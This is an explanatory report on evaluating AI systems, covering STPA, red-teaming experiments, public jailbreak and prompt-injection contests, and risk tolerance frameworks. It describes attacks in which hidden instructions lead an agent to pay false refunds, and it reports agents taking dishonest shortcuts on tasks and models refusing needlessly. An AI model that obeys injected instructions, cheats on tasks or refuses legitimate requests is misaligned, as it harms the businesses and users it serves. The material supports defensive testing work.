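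First, the analysts list the losses they want to avoid, such as paying fraudsters or failing to pay customers what they are owed. They then list hazards, which are conditions that would lead to a loss if circumstances were bad enough. One hazard is that the assistant pays for goods that nobody returned. Reversing this hazard gives the safety constraint that the assistant must not pay for such goods.

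Second, they map the control structure. A controller may be a person, a team or a program. At the shop, the finance manager controls the assistant by setting its refund limit and suspending the assistant if necessary, and the assistant controls payments by sending instructions to the payment company. The analysts also draw the feedback, which is the information each controller gets back. For example, the manager receives a total of all refunds once a month.

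Third, the analysts take each control action and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

| Control action | Nobody takes it | Someone takes it when it is harmful | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant pays a refund | A customer with a faulty heater gets nothing | It pays for an order that never existed | It pays before the goods come back | Does not apply to a single payment |
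| The manager suspends the assistant | Fraud continues | A false alarm leaves honest customers waiting | The manager acts after three weeks of losses | The manager restarts it before engineers fix the fault |

Fourth, they work out how each unsafe action could happen. The manager might suspend the assistant three weeks late because the refund total arrives only once a month, or because the manager wrongly believes that the payment company blocks suspicious refunds. A daily total and an alarm would fix the first cause, and they take little work to add at the design stage. A tester who attacks the assistant only by e-mail could show that false refunds are possible, but would have no reason to ask how often the manager gets a report.

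STPA does not estimate how likely each problem is. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) contrasts it on this point with failure mode and effects analysis, an older technique in which analysts look for ways each part of a system could fail. The shop would have to get its probabilities elsewhere.

### Trials of STPA

*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compares three techniques on safety-critical software. Participants who used STPA scored 12% higher on effectiveness than those who used failure mode and effects analysis, and 21% higher than those who used fault trees. STPA took 22 minutes longer on average than failure mode and effects analysis, and fault trees were the most efficient technique. The three did not differ significantly in how easy participants found them to understand or use.

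At Google, two engineers working part-time for five months applied STPA to the reliability of a service. According to Mylius, they found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This suggests that a small team can produce useful results, but the judgement about the incidents was made in hindsight, when it is easier to see which defects mattered.

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) describe the most detailed trial on an AI product, a text-to-image system. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed 8 developers and evaluators to learn how people build and use such systems. They then applied STPA separately to the preparation of training data, the combination of the model with its filters, and a film-maker's use of the finished product. Each analysis took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours, and in total they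 identified 47 unsafe control actions (22, 16 and 9).

Many of these scenarios were about people. In one, the team responsible for ethics might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to build them in. In another, the product team never saw the results of the filter that checks finished images, so it might set the wrong limits for the model. Rismani and colleagues point out that published research seldom covers problems of this kind, because companies keep their internal processes confidential. They also noticed that a filter meant to remove foreign words from the training data might delete new English words used by particular social groups. The system would then fail to recognise those words when artists from those groups used them.

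Rismani and colleagues had no detailed information about the model, so reviewers evidently can find plausible problems without it. It is unknown how many of the 47 problems would have occurred in a real product. The researchers checked their results against published research and reported incidents, and they call the work a proof of concept. No second group reviewed the same system without STPA, and the researchers had no list of known faults to calculate what share they had missed.

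Mylius applied STPA to a more capable system, an AI agent that helps with research inside the company that developed it, and concluded that the method can identify causes that a less structured discussion may miss. This too was a demonstration on paper. Mylius also suggests that language models could do more of the work if the analysis follows fixed steps. A model could fill in the table of unsafe actions for hundreds of control actions, but an early Microsoft tool for STRIDE generated very long lists of threats that users had to prune by hand, and its successor dropped the feature. Tests of language models as reviewers should therefore measure the wrong and missed threats, as Scandariato and colleagues did, as well as the length of the list.

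### Reading a program compared with running it

None of these trials compared review with testing. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985) did so for program code. The participants were 32 professional programmers, from NASA and the contractor Computer Sciences Corporation, and 42 advanced students. The four programs, including a text formatter and a database of references, contained 34 faults. Some were the original programmers' mistakes, and the researchers planted others.

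Each participant examined three programs, using a different technique for each. In code reading, they worked out what each small piece of the program did, combined these findings into a description of the whole program, and compared that description with the specification. In functional testing, they chose inputs from the specification and checked the outputs. In structural testing, they used the code to choose inputs that would run every statement at least once.

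The professionals found more faults by reading than with either kind of testing, and found them faster, even though they mainly used functional testing in their own work and the programs had no comments. The students' results were less clear. In one group, reading and functional testing did equally well, and both did better than structural testing. In the other, there was no difference between the three methods.

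The techniques also found different kinds of faults. Readers found more interface faults, where parts of a program fit together badly, and functional testers found more control faults, where the program takes the wrong path. Readers gave the most accurate estimates of the share of faults they had found, and functional testers gave the least accurate. So people don't always judge their own reviews as poorly as the students in the STRIDE study did. Basili and Selby's readers had a short program to read and could see which parts they had not understood, whereas the STRIDE teams had to imagine threats that nobody had written down.

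All 34 faults in the experiment were in the code. Basili and Selby left out mistakes in the requirements and specifications, which are what a design review is mainly supposed to find. Their results support careful reading as a way to find faults, but the experiment did not directly test whether reading a plan is useful.

### How little the techniques overlap

Later security research compared four techniques on medical record systems. In exploratory penetration testing, people improvise attacks. In systematic penetration testing, they write test cases in advance and then carry them out. In automated penetration testing, a tool carries out the attacks. Static analysis is the closest of the four to a review, because its tools scan the source code for suspicious patterns without running it.

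Austin and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, extended earlier work by Austin and Williams to three such systems. The four techniques they compared found largely different weaknesses. Static analysis found the most coding bugs, and systematic penetration testing found the most design flaws, such as a missing identity check. People who attack a running system can therefore find design flaws. But none of the four techniques was a design review, so the study does not show whether a design review would have found more of them.

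*Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system with almost four million lines of code. The hourly rates come from students' work.

| Technique | Weaknesses found | More severe ones | Found by no other technique | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory penetration testing | 185 | 165 | 157 | 2.22 |
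| Systematic penetration testing | 37 | 32 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Automated penetration testing | 23 | 17 | 13 | 0.55 |
| Static analysis | 823 | 142 | 822 | 1.17 |

Only 30 of the 1,033 different weaknesses (about 3%) were found by more than one technique. The other three techniques found only one of the weaknesses that static analysis found. A team that relied on static analysis would have had by far the longest list, but would have missed most of the severe weaknesses. The totals do not reflect equal amounts of work, since 62 students took part in the exploratory testing.

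The two studies disagree about the speed of automated penetration testing. Austin and colleagues found it the most efficient method by far, at 22 and 71 weaknesses an hour on the two systems where they could use it. Elder and colleagues found it the least efficient. They suspect the earlier study counted every correct alert as a separate weakness. In their own data, about 34 alerts from the automated tools pointed to each distinct weakness, so measured speed depends heavily on how researchers count.

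The low overlap gives managers a reason to use several techniques. However, Elder (2024) reports in *Applying Software Security Assessments in Realistic Contexts* that practitioners often consider fewer techniques sufficient, even though using more would improve the results.

### Do the results carry over to AI?

The case for combining techniques probably carries over to AI systems, because reviewers and attackers look at different things there at least as much as they do with medical records software. A reviewer reading the plan for the refund assistant would see that it sends the manager a monthly report, which doesn't appear in its replies to customers. The plan doesn't show how the assistant reacts to a cleverly worded e-mail, but an attacker can find out by reading its replies. However, the 3% overlap was between four techniques on one program, and there is no reason to expect the same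 figure for a design review and a red-team exercise on a language model.

Basili and Selby's result for code reading applies to only part of an AI system. The experiment is encouraging for the parts reviewers can read, which are the program that connects the assistant to the payment company, the list of permissions and the written instructions to the model. Reviewers cannot read the trained model in this way, so the technique that worked best for the professionals cannot be used on the component that most needs checking.

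The STRIDE results may be too optimistic for AI. The experts counted missed threats against a catalogue written for ordinary software, so a threat outside the catalogue did not count as missed. Ordinary software usually keeps data and instructions separate, but a language model may follow an instruction that it finds in the data. A team could work through the whole catalogue and still overlook this threat. But reviewers who know about it can add it to the checklist without changing the rest of the procedure.

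A better experiment for AI would resemble Basili and Selby's. Researchers could plant known faults in the design of an AI agent, have several teams review it, then build the agent and have other teams attack it. This would measure the share of faults each method finds and identify the faults that reviewers could have caught before anyone paid for training.

### What a review cannot see

Even a perfect review of a plan would miss the mistakes engineers make when they build the system. For example, a plan may limit an assistant to spending £50 in total without approval, while the program applies the limit to each payment separately and so allows ten £50 payments in a row. Austin and colleagues cite an estimate that design flaws and coding bugs are about equally common. If so, a perfect review would still leave about half of an ordinary system's faults in place.

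A trained model can also have faults that are in neither the plan nor the code. Galinkin gives the example of a dataset for training malware detectors which records, among hundreds of other details, the language setting of the computer used to build each program. A model trained on it might learn to treat a Chinese setting as a sign of malware and block harmless Chinese software. A careful reviewer could notice the language setting in the list of inputs and raise this possibility, but only testing the trained model can show whether it learned the association, and how strongly.

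In other cases the reviewer has much less information to work from. Galinkin also describes researchers who put a small piece of black tape on a 35 mph speed limit sign, which made a Tesla's cruise control read it as 85. A reviewer could well have asked what happens if the car misreads a sign, but could not have worked out from a diagram of the system that this particular piece of tape would cause a misreading, because the weakness came from what the model had learned about the shapes of numbers.

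The structured techniques do not remove this difficulty. Rismani and colleagues left the inside of the text-to-image model out of their analysis because they found it hard to divide into components or describe as a set of controllers. Mylius likewise uses STPA for the system around the model and treats the study of the model's internal workings as a separate field. In both cases, the analysts have to assume how the model behaves.

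Reviewers can, however, limit the damage from behaviour they cannot predict. If the payment company refuses to send more than £500 a day on the assistant's instructions, that limits the shop's daily loss, whether the cause is a fraudster's trick or a habit the model picked up in training. The reviewers can also list everything the plan assumes about the model, for example that it ignores instructions inside customers' e-mails, and require a test of each assumption before release. If a test fails, the plan goes back to the reviewers, who now have information about the model that they lacked at their first meeting.

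## Experiments and competitions that measure red teaming

The plan for the shop's refund assistant assumes that it ignores instructions in customers' e-mails. Testers can check this only by attacking a working version. What they find depends on who they are, what they know about the system and what they count as a success. Researchers have started to measure the effects of these factors in controlled experiments and in public competitions that have drawn millions of attacks.

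### From scope to retest

A red-team exercise starts from a threat model. At the shop, the attacker might be a stranger with an e-mail account, a few weeks of patience and no inside knowledge, who wants a refund for goods that nobody returned. The threat model also sets how much of the system to attack. In its lessons from 100 products, Microsoft's red team urges testers to attack the whole system, not only the model. In one of its cases, a video-processing AI service contained an outdated software component. Testers who only exchanged messages with the model would have missed this flaw, because a malicious upload could have given an attacker access to internal resources without fooling the model.

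Next, the developer decides how much to show the testers. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it gave testers from the American and British governments documents on the design of its safeguards, a list of known weaknesses, and live scores from its classifiers (programs that flag harmful content). It also gave them versions of the model that do not refuse requests. This access let the testers concentrate on likely weak spots, but it makes their success rate a poor estimate of an outsider's. If the shop shows its testers the assistant's written instructions, it should ask them to repeat any successful attack from an ordinary e-mail account.

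The developer also has to find testers. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers who spoke 45 languages between them, according to its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). Talent for this work is hard to predict. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the top attacker on the American company's original contest platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. In one set of totals on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants broke any of the 26 models. If a company hired five of these participants at random, there would be a 22% chance that none of them had broken a model.

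The testers then receive written instructions and start attacking, in a place where a successful attack cannot hurt anyone. The shop would need a copy of its system with invented customers and a dummy payment account. Before a contest, Gray Swan attacks its own simulated environments to see whether an AI agent could escape from them, and it monitors the agents during the contest. Its rules require a person to direct each agent under test, and it bars anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent.

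Someone has to judge which attacks succeeded. This is easy at the shop, because the payment record shows whether money left the account. Deciding whether an attack produced harmful text takes more judgement, and a single success may be luck. In one contest, Gray Swan counted an attack only if it worked in every one of several test cases.

A red team's report should give the exact version and settings of the system, the instructions, the successful attacks and the number of failed ones, so that a stranger can repeat the work. Engineers then choose a repair, such as more training, a filter or narrower permissions. Afterwards the testers repeat the original attack and try new variants, since the repair may block only the original wording. They also check that the system still handles ordinary requests, because an assistant could pass any fraud test by refusing every refund.

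### How the instructions change the result

Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found thirteen ways in which red-teaming instructions differ, including length, rules, incentives and the expertise they call for. One exercise simply told people to make the AI behave badly, while others gave them categories of harm with criteria for each. The researchers then ran an experiment to test how much the wording alone matters.

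The researchers took five sets of instructions that human testers had received from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. A language model rewrote each set to target one of three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) at one of three levels of precision. For bodily harm, the target was physical harm in general at the vaguest level, loss of life at the middle level, and instructions for making the poison ricin at the most precise level.

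This produced 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 instruction sets. A small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks from each set, and an automated procedure refined them. The researchers tried each attack on five models that anyone can download, and 20,812 of the 22,500 attempts gave usable results. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each reply on a ten-point scale, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

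| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Precision about the harm | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples of attacks or harms | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The effect of precision varied by type of harm, which the averages don't show. As the instructions became more precise, the attack success rate fell from 19.2% to 15.3% for harm to autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, vague attacks about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time and more precise ones only about 5%. Naming a notorious danger probably triggers refusals that a vaguer request avoids.

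The length of the instructions was the strongest predictor of how well the attacker performed. Feffer and colleagues suggest that short instructions leave the attacker free to use what it already knows and long ones give it plenty of material, while medium ones restrict it without helping much. When they adjusted for other differences, short instructions worked better than long ones.

The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker. Both came with the original five texts, so instructions with examples also differed in many other ways from instructions without them. The researchers varied the precision and the kind of harm systematically, so they can be more confident about those effects.

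On average, switching to another kind of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and switching to another target model by a factor of 1.31. From a starting success rate of 17%, increases of this size would give rates of about 20% and 21%. What the testers looked for therefore mattered nearly as much as which model they attacked. But all the factors in the statistical analysis together explained only about a tenth of the variation, so the outcome of any single attack was mostly unpredictable.

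A higher success rate does not necessarily mean a better exercise. An attacker with vague instructions can succeed by getting a fairly mild output, which counts as much as a recipe for poison. A company that worries about poisons learns more from precise instructions, even if they lower the rate. Feffer and colleagues also point out that an exercise cannot rule out harms its instructions don't cover, and they think a success rate cannot be interpreted without knowing the instructions.

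To check that the patterns did not come from one weak attacker, the researchers repeated the experiment with a leading commercial model, first as the attacker and then as a target. The main patterns held in both cases, but they may not hold for people. A language model is sensitive to small changes in wording, and its safety training can interfere when it acts as an attacker. The researchers had to turn off GLM-4.7-Flash's reasoning mode because the model refused to write attacks with it on. A person who has agreed to attack a chatbot is unlikely to refuse after reading a definition of harm, but may get bored, or stop when the prize looks out of reach.

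Psychologists have found that how a task is framed affects people's decisions and creativity, so framing probably affects human testers too, though the direction of the effect is unknown. Feffer and colleagues say that simulations cannot replace studies of people. The organisers of a large competition could run such a study fairly cheaply by randomly assigning participants different instructions.

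### What a success rate measures

Two companies could test the same AI assistant and report attack success rates of 2% and 64%, if the first counted the share of attempts that succeeded and the second counted the share of harmful requests for which any of 50 attempts worked. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

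In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that comparisons of this kind are common in research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. They liken them to calling a new medical treatment better because more of its patients were alive after two years than patients on the old treatment were after three. Adding more patients would not make that comparison fair.

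They set two conditions for comparing success rates. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing. This requires specifying what counts as harm, which harmful requests the attackers might make, what resources they have, and how to combine repeated attempts. The second, measurement validity, is that the test must measure the quantity it is supposed to. A precise definition is not enough. Researchers could define a harmful reply as one that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure that perfectly, but they would learn nothing about safety.

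Even two systems with the same success rate per attempt can differ greatly when attackers can retry. On a hypothetical system A, 10% of harmful requests always work and the rest never do, while on system B every request works 10% of the time. A test with one attempt per request gives 10% for both. With 20 attempts per request, the share of requests that succeed at least once is still 10% for A but 88% for B. Chouldechova and colleagues found signs of this problem when they tested 100 harmful prompts at different "temperatures", a setting that controls how random a model's replies are. The average success rate for single attempts hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the rates for individual prompts became much more spread out.

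Success rates also depend on whether they are calculated per submission or per model reply. In the contest that required success in every test case, Gray Swan recorded 4,389 successes in 64,844 submissions, a rate of 6.8%. The models had given 606,345 replies, so the rate per reply was 0.7%. Comparing a per-submission rate from one contest with a per-reply rate from another could therefore produce an error of nearly a factor of ten.

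Judges make mistakes too, and these matter most when few attacks succeed. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that use tools, compared its AI judge with two people on 100 conversations and found 95% agreement, but only on whether an assistant that had behaved safely had also explicitly refused. If a judge were equally accurate about harm and 2% of attacks succeeded, it would correctly flag 1.9% of all attacks and wrongly flag another 4.9%, for a reported success rate of 6.8%. More than 70% of the reported successes would be false alarms. People should therefore check the reported successes by hand, which is practical because there are few of them.

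Another weakness of some tests is that the AI model scoring the final replies also helps to write or guide attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of three small models, discloses that this was true of some of its own attacks. Such attacks may improve at producing replies that the scoring model rates highly, whether or not anyone could use those replies to cause harm.

Comparisons within a single exercise avoid many of these problems. If the same people attack two versions of the refund assistant for the same number of hours, under the same rules and with the same judge, the shop can learn which version is harder to break, but it still cannot compare either version's rate with a figure from another company's brochure.

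### Single prompts and whole conversations

In November 2026 Anthropic published *Building strong safety evaluations*, a critique of tests like its own. The paper points out that calling a model safer than its predecessor means only that the new model scored better on tests somebody built. One of its main concerns is tests that use a single prompt. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, describes Anthropic's example of a user who presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation shows an intention to target vulnerable people.

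Anthropic recommends that a second AI model play the user and react to each reply, so that each conversation can go differently. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate. This standard is sensible, but it makes the result depend on the length of the conversation. A model that gives a bad reply 1% of the time would fail about 5% of five-reply conversations and 18% of twenty-reply ones, so testers have to report conversation length along with the failure rate.

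The company also warns against treating refusals as a measure of safety. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on such a test, although a person in crisis may need sympathy and directions to human help. Tests should count needless refusals as well as harmful answers. AI judges may also pass a harmful answer because it includes a warning, and some favour longer answers or models from their own developer.

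Cisco found that testing a model with single prompts can understate its vulnerability to longer attacks. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the company tested 15 commercial models with roughly 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 attacks spread over several messages. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* reports that the attack success rate rose from 2.74% with single prompts to 24.68% in conversations for GPT-5.4, and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic's models refused nearly all the single prompts, but between 11% and 16% of the longer attacks succeeded against them.

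Against Amazon's Nova Lite, however, the success rate was almost 35 percentage points lower in conversations than with single prompts. If conversations only gave an attacker more chances, the rate should not have been lower. The two tests probably used different kinds of attack, in which case the gap reflects the attacks' content as well as their length. Cisco sells security products and benefits from alarming results, but this result would not obviously help its sales. A developer needs both tests to learn how well its model resists attacks.

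A single setting could also change the result. In the standard configuration of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, 88% of the longer attacks succeeded, the worst result of all. With its reasoning mode on, the rate was 45 percentage points lower.

### What the competitions found

Anyone can attack in public competitions, so the organisers get a much wider range of ideas than a company's own team could supply. The largest contest of its time ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute offered $171,800 in prizes for making AI agents do any of 44 harmful things, which the organisers released in four waves. According to Gray Swan (2025), participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 anonymous models and succeeded 62,000 times, or about once in every 29 attempts.

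Even the best-defended models failed many times. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, ranks first on Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard*, with attacks succeeding in 1.45% of chats, or 1,636 times. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o was 2.42%.

Small differences in such a table need careful interpretation. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku both have a rate of 2.45%, but the version of o3 in the table is dated ten days after the contest ended. Its attackers could therefore build on a month of other people's discoveries, and Gray Swan reports that attacks made for one model often worked on others. Despite the equal rates, o3 may have been the harder target.

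A 2026 contest focused on indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something an agent will read. According to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against each model. In October 2026, Gray Swan opened another contest on the same type of attack, with $300,000 in prizes.

Developers seem to have improved their defences. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that in the first contest, in September 2024, clever attackers could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day. Some Chinese models fell within minutes. Fredrikson says that models have since become much more robust, and that attacking agents now takes more technical skill, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. If so, a falling success rate may partly reflect a shortage of good attackers.

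Gray Swan now publishes results for each model in its tracker. In a contest from 16 to 27 November 2026, success rates per attempt against 24 models ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. At 0.3%, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 230 independent attempts. The company's own researchers also run fixed tests. Here are the results for three models released that month:

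| Model | Chemical weapons: attempts that broke the safeguards | Biological weapons: attempts that broke the safeguards | Ordinary tasks: runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The last column involves no attacker. It shows how often an agent took a dishonest shortcut to complete a task, averaged over 25 scenarios.

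The difference between the 0.3% and the 3.4% average from 2025 doesn't show that models have become ten times safer. The first figure is for the best model, the second is an average over 22 models, and the tasks and attackers differed too. Comparisons within each contest are more reliable.

Gray Swan has conflicts of interest, because it ranks models made by its own customers and sponsors and sells protection against the attacks it publicises. Gray Swan (2026) announced that it had raised $40 million, mainly from venture capital firms, and named Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its services. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the start-up Reflection AI paid for the October prizes. As a precaution, Gray Swan does not tell participants which model they are attacking, so they cannot favour or punish a particular developer. It also keeps the questions in its fixed tests secret so that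 they stay out of training data, but this prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair.

### The dispute over "security theater"

In 2024, Feffer and others asked in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* whether AI red teaming was security theater, meaning measures that make people feel safe without doing much to protect them. They criticized the activity for lacking structure and standards. A company could choose its testers, limit their time, decide what counted as failure and then announce that it had red-teamed its product.

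The later experiment on instructions strengthens this criticism. A company that wanted a low success rate could give its testers instructions of medium length, with definitions and no examples. It would not have to falsify anything, and if it kept the instructions secret, nobody outside the company could tell.

Defenders of red teaming reply that fixed tests are worse. Andy Zou, one of the researchers behind the 2025 competition, argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that fixed tests give a false sense of security, because their designers choose in advance which behaviour to test and the attacks do not adapt to the defences. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly says that security tests have to keep changing, because real attackers keep looking for new methods and adjust them to each target. It recommends competitions as one way to do this.

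Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* that fixed tests miss rare failures, while adaptive, automated searches for the most effective attack tend to find odd strings that no real user would type. Their method searches for whole categories of ordinary questions that lead a model to break its developer's rules. For the shop, such a category might be messages from people who want to return a gift and have no order number. A failure there would cost the shop money every week, even if nobody was trying to defraud it.

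Defenders of red teaming are right that people who adapt their attacks find things that fixed lists miss, and the contests produced tens of thousands of examples. But this does not answer the criticism, which is about what a company may conclude from an exercise that it designed and reported itself. However skilled the testers are, the exercise is only for show if no result could change the company's plans. A company can meet the criticism by publishing the instructions and the number of attempts, and by stating beforehand which results would delay the release.

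Fixed tests are still better for tracking a product over time, because engineers can repeat them exactly. They also work well alongside contests. Gray Swan, for example, reuses attacks from its contests in later tests. These attacks become less useful as developers train their models to resist them, so the tests need a regular supply of new ones.

### Unfinished snapshots and final systems

A snapshot is a saved copy of a model from some point in its development. OpenAI reports that the outside testers of GPT-4o had several months with snapshots from different stages of training and safeguard development. Government testers sometimes get snapshots too. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes tests for unwanted behaviour on two released Claude models and a pre-release snapshot of a third, Opus 4.5.

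Testing snapshots of a model during training is useful mainly because the developer can still act on the results. If testers find a weakness that comes from the training, the developer can change the data or the rewards, and comparing successive snapshots may show when the weakness appeared. After release, the developer will be under more pressure to settle for a filter instead of fixing the training.

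However, a snapshot is a poor substitute for the finished product, and testing one can overstate or understate the product's risks. A snapshot may fail against attacks that later safety training will stop, or seem harmless because it cannot yet send e-mail or make payments. Only the final system has all the tools, filters and settings that customers will use, and the difference that one setting made to Grok shows why tests have to include them.

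Testing the final system doesn't settle the matter for good, since developers keep changing it. OpenAI says that risk scores may need renewed checks, and that it may repeat red teaming after changes to code or infrastructure, or when new threats appear. How much an old result is still worth depends on whether the attack succeeded:

| Result | What it shows at the time | What remains after a change |
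|---|---|---|
| An attack worked on a snapshot | This version has a weakness, and retraining is still possible | A test to repeat on every later version |
| No attack worked on a snapshot | These testers could not break this version | Very little, especially once the model has tools |
| An attack worked on the final system | Customers are exposed now | A test of the repair, and of the next model |
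| No attack worked on the final system | The best evidence available about the product, within the limits of the sample | Some evidence about parts that the change did not affect |
| A success rate from either | How often these attacks worked under these conditions | A baseline, if testers repeat the same procedure |

A successful attack stays useful because engineers can retry it. A test that finds no successful attack gives them nothing specific to retry, and even a small change in the wording of the assistant's instructions may make its result outdated.

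Whether the shop has to test again also depends on what changed. Suppose its testers have confirmed that the payment company rejects any refund above £500. If the supplier of the rented model replaces it with a new version, that result still holds, because the limit does not depend on the model. But the finding that the assistant ignored 300 hostile e-mails no longer holds, so the shop has to test that again. A program could rerun every attack that ever worked on the same day, and people could then spend a few days looking for new ones.

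## Studies of how well risk is estimated

The testers can tell the shop how many of their attacks on the refund assistant worked. The decision to launch it also depends on how many fraudsters will try, how much each success will cost and how much loss the shop can bear. Risk assessors combine these figures. Many of their methods are decades old, and researchers have found that two competent teams can use the same method on the same system and get very different answers.

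### From a list of harms to a decision

A full assessment has six steps, shown here with invented figures for the shop:

1. Identify the harms. The list includes false refunds, wrongly refused refunds and leaks of customers' addresses.
2. Model the path to each harm. For a false refund, a fraudster sends a hostile e-mail, the assistant obeys it, the payment company accepts the instruction, and nobody reverses the payment in time.
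3. Estimate likelihood and severity. With the same figures as before (500 hostile e-mails a month, of which 0.2% succeed at £200 each), the expected loss is £200 a month.
4. Compare the estimate with the risk tolerance, the level of risk that the shop has decided not to exceed. Suppose this is £100 a month.
5. Add safeguards. A filter that stops 60% of the attacks that would have succeeded lowers the expected loss to £80.
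6. Estimate again, and include any harm from the safeguard itself. If the filter also holds back 0.5% of 4,000 genuine e-mails, 20 customers a month get no reply.

The shop should choose its tolerance before anyone sees the estimate. Otherwise a manager who wants to launch can pick a figure just above the estimate. Writing out the path lets different people check different parts of it. The red team can measure how often the assistant obeys a hostile e-mail, and the payment company knows how often it manages to reverse a payment.

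### How tolerance, capability and safeguards fix one another

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Campos, Papadatos and colleagues adapted this procedure for companies that train the most capable models, drawing on practice in aviation and nuclear power. Most of them work at SaferAI, a French non-profit. They point out that AI companies' safety policies generally ignore the risk management literature and lack a well-defined risk tolerance. Without one, they warn, risk can keep rising from model to model while safeguards become less adequate.

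The framework starts with the risks that researchers have already described. A developer may drop one only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. Red teamers then look for risks missing from the list, without limiting themselves to categories chosen in advance. For example, an assessor might assume that a model can help to make a biological weapon only if it learned the biology in training. A model that can read very long documents could learn it from papers that a user pastes in, so the assessor would have to redo the analysis of how the model could lead to harm.

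Campos and colleagues prefer to express risk tolerance as the probability per year of a stated amount of damage. Where severity is hard to quantify, they accept the probability of a described scenario, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That figure is only an illustration, but it is far looser than aviation standards. A 10% chance each year adds up to about 65% over ten years. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance for AI, as they do for aviation. Until they do, developers should write one down, because a company's choice of safeguards implies a tolerance even if the company never states it.

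Developers then translate the tolerance into pairs of measurements. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable sign that risk is rising, such as a model's score on a dangerous task. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works. When the KRI reaches a set value, the KCI must also reach one. In an invented example from Campos and colleagues, a developer wants to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in economic damage from cyberattacks below 1%. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the developer must maintain "security level 3" on a scale of protection against theft of the model.

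Any two of the three quantities (tolerance, KRI threshold and KCI threshold) determine the third. In a simplified version,

remaining risk = risk without safeguards × share of attacks that the safeguards miss.

With a tolerance of 1% a year, and further invented figures, the rule works out like this:

| Cybench score | Yearly chance of a major attack without safeguards | Share of attacks the safeguards must stop |
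|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | 50% |
| 60% | 4% | 75% |
| 80% | 10% | 90% |

If the best available safeguards stop 80% of attacks, the developer can accept a risk of at most 5% before safeguards are applied. Its models will reach that level of risk at some score between 60% and 80%. Campos and colleagues say developers are usually in this position. Few safeguards exist against the most serious harms, so a developer can mainly vary how capable its models are. If the safeguards cannot reach the required level, development has to stop until they can.

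One KCI is not enough, because protecting a model from theft does not stop a paying customer from misusing it. Campos and colleagues also want developers to measure how well they prevent misuse, for instance by counting the conversations each month in which someone gets past the safeguards. Beyond a certain level of capability, developers would also need positive evidence that a model which could cause great harm will not do so. As of early 2025, nobody had shown how to provide strong evidence of this kind for a language model.

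The last part of the framework sets out who makes decisions about risk. Each risk has a senior manager as its owner, and a chief risk officer who owns no risks challenges the managers' decisions. The board supervises both, and auditors report to the board, not to the teams they audit. Campos and colleagues separate these roles because managers with a deadline may otherwise put the deadline ahead of safety. A register records each risk's owner, its level before and after safeguards, its indicators and the plan for reducing it.

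### Doing the work before training

Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of this work before the final training run because some safeguards, such as strong protection against theft, take a long time to build. Developers who assess risk well before launch are also under less commercial pressure to cut corners to meet a release date. During training, they then only have to measure the indicators and look for risks that the original list missed.

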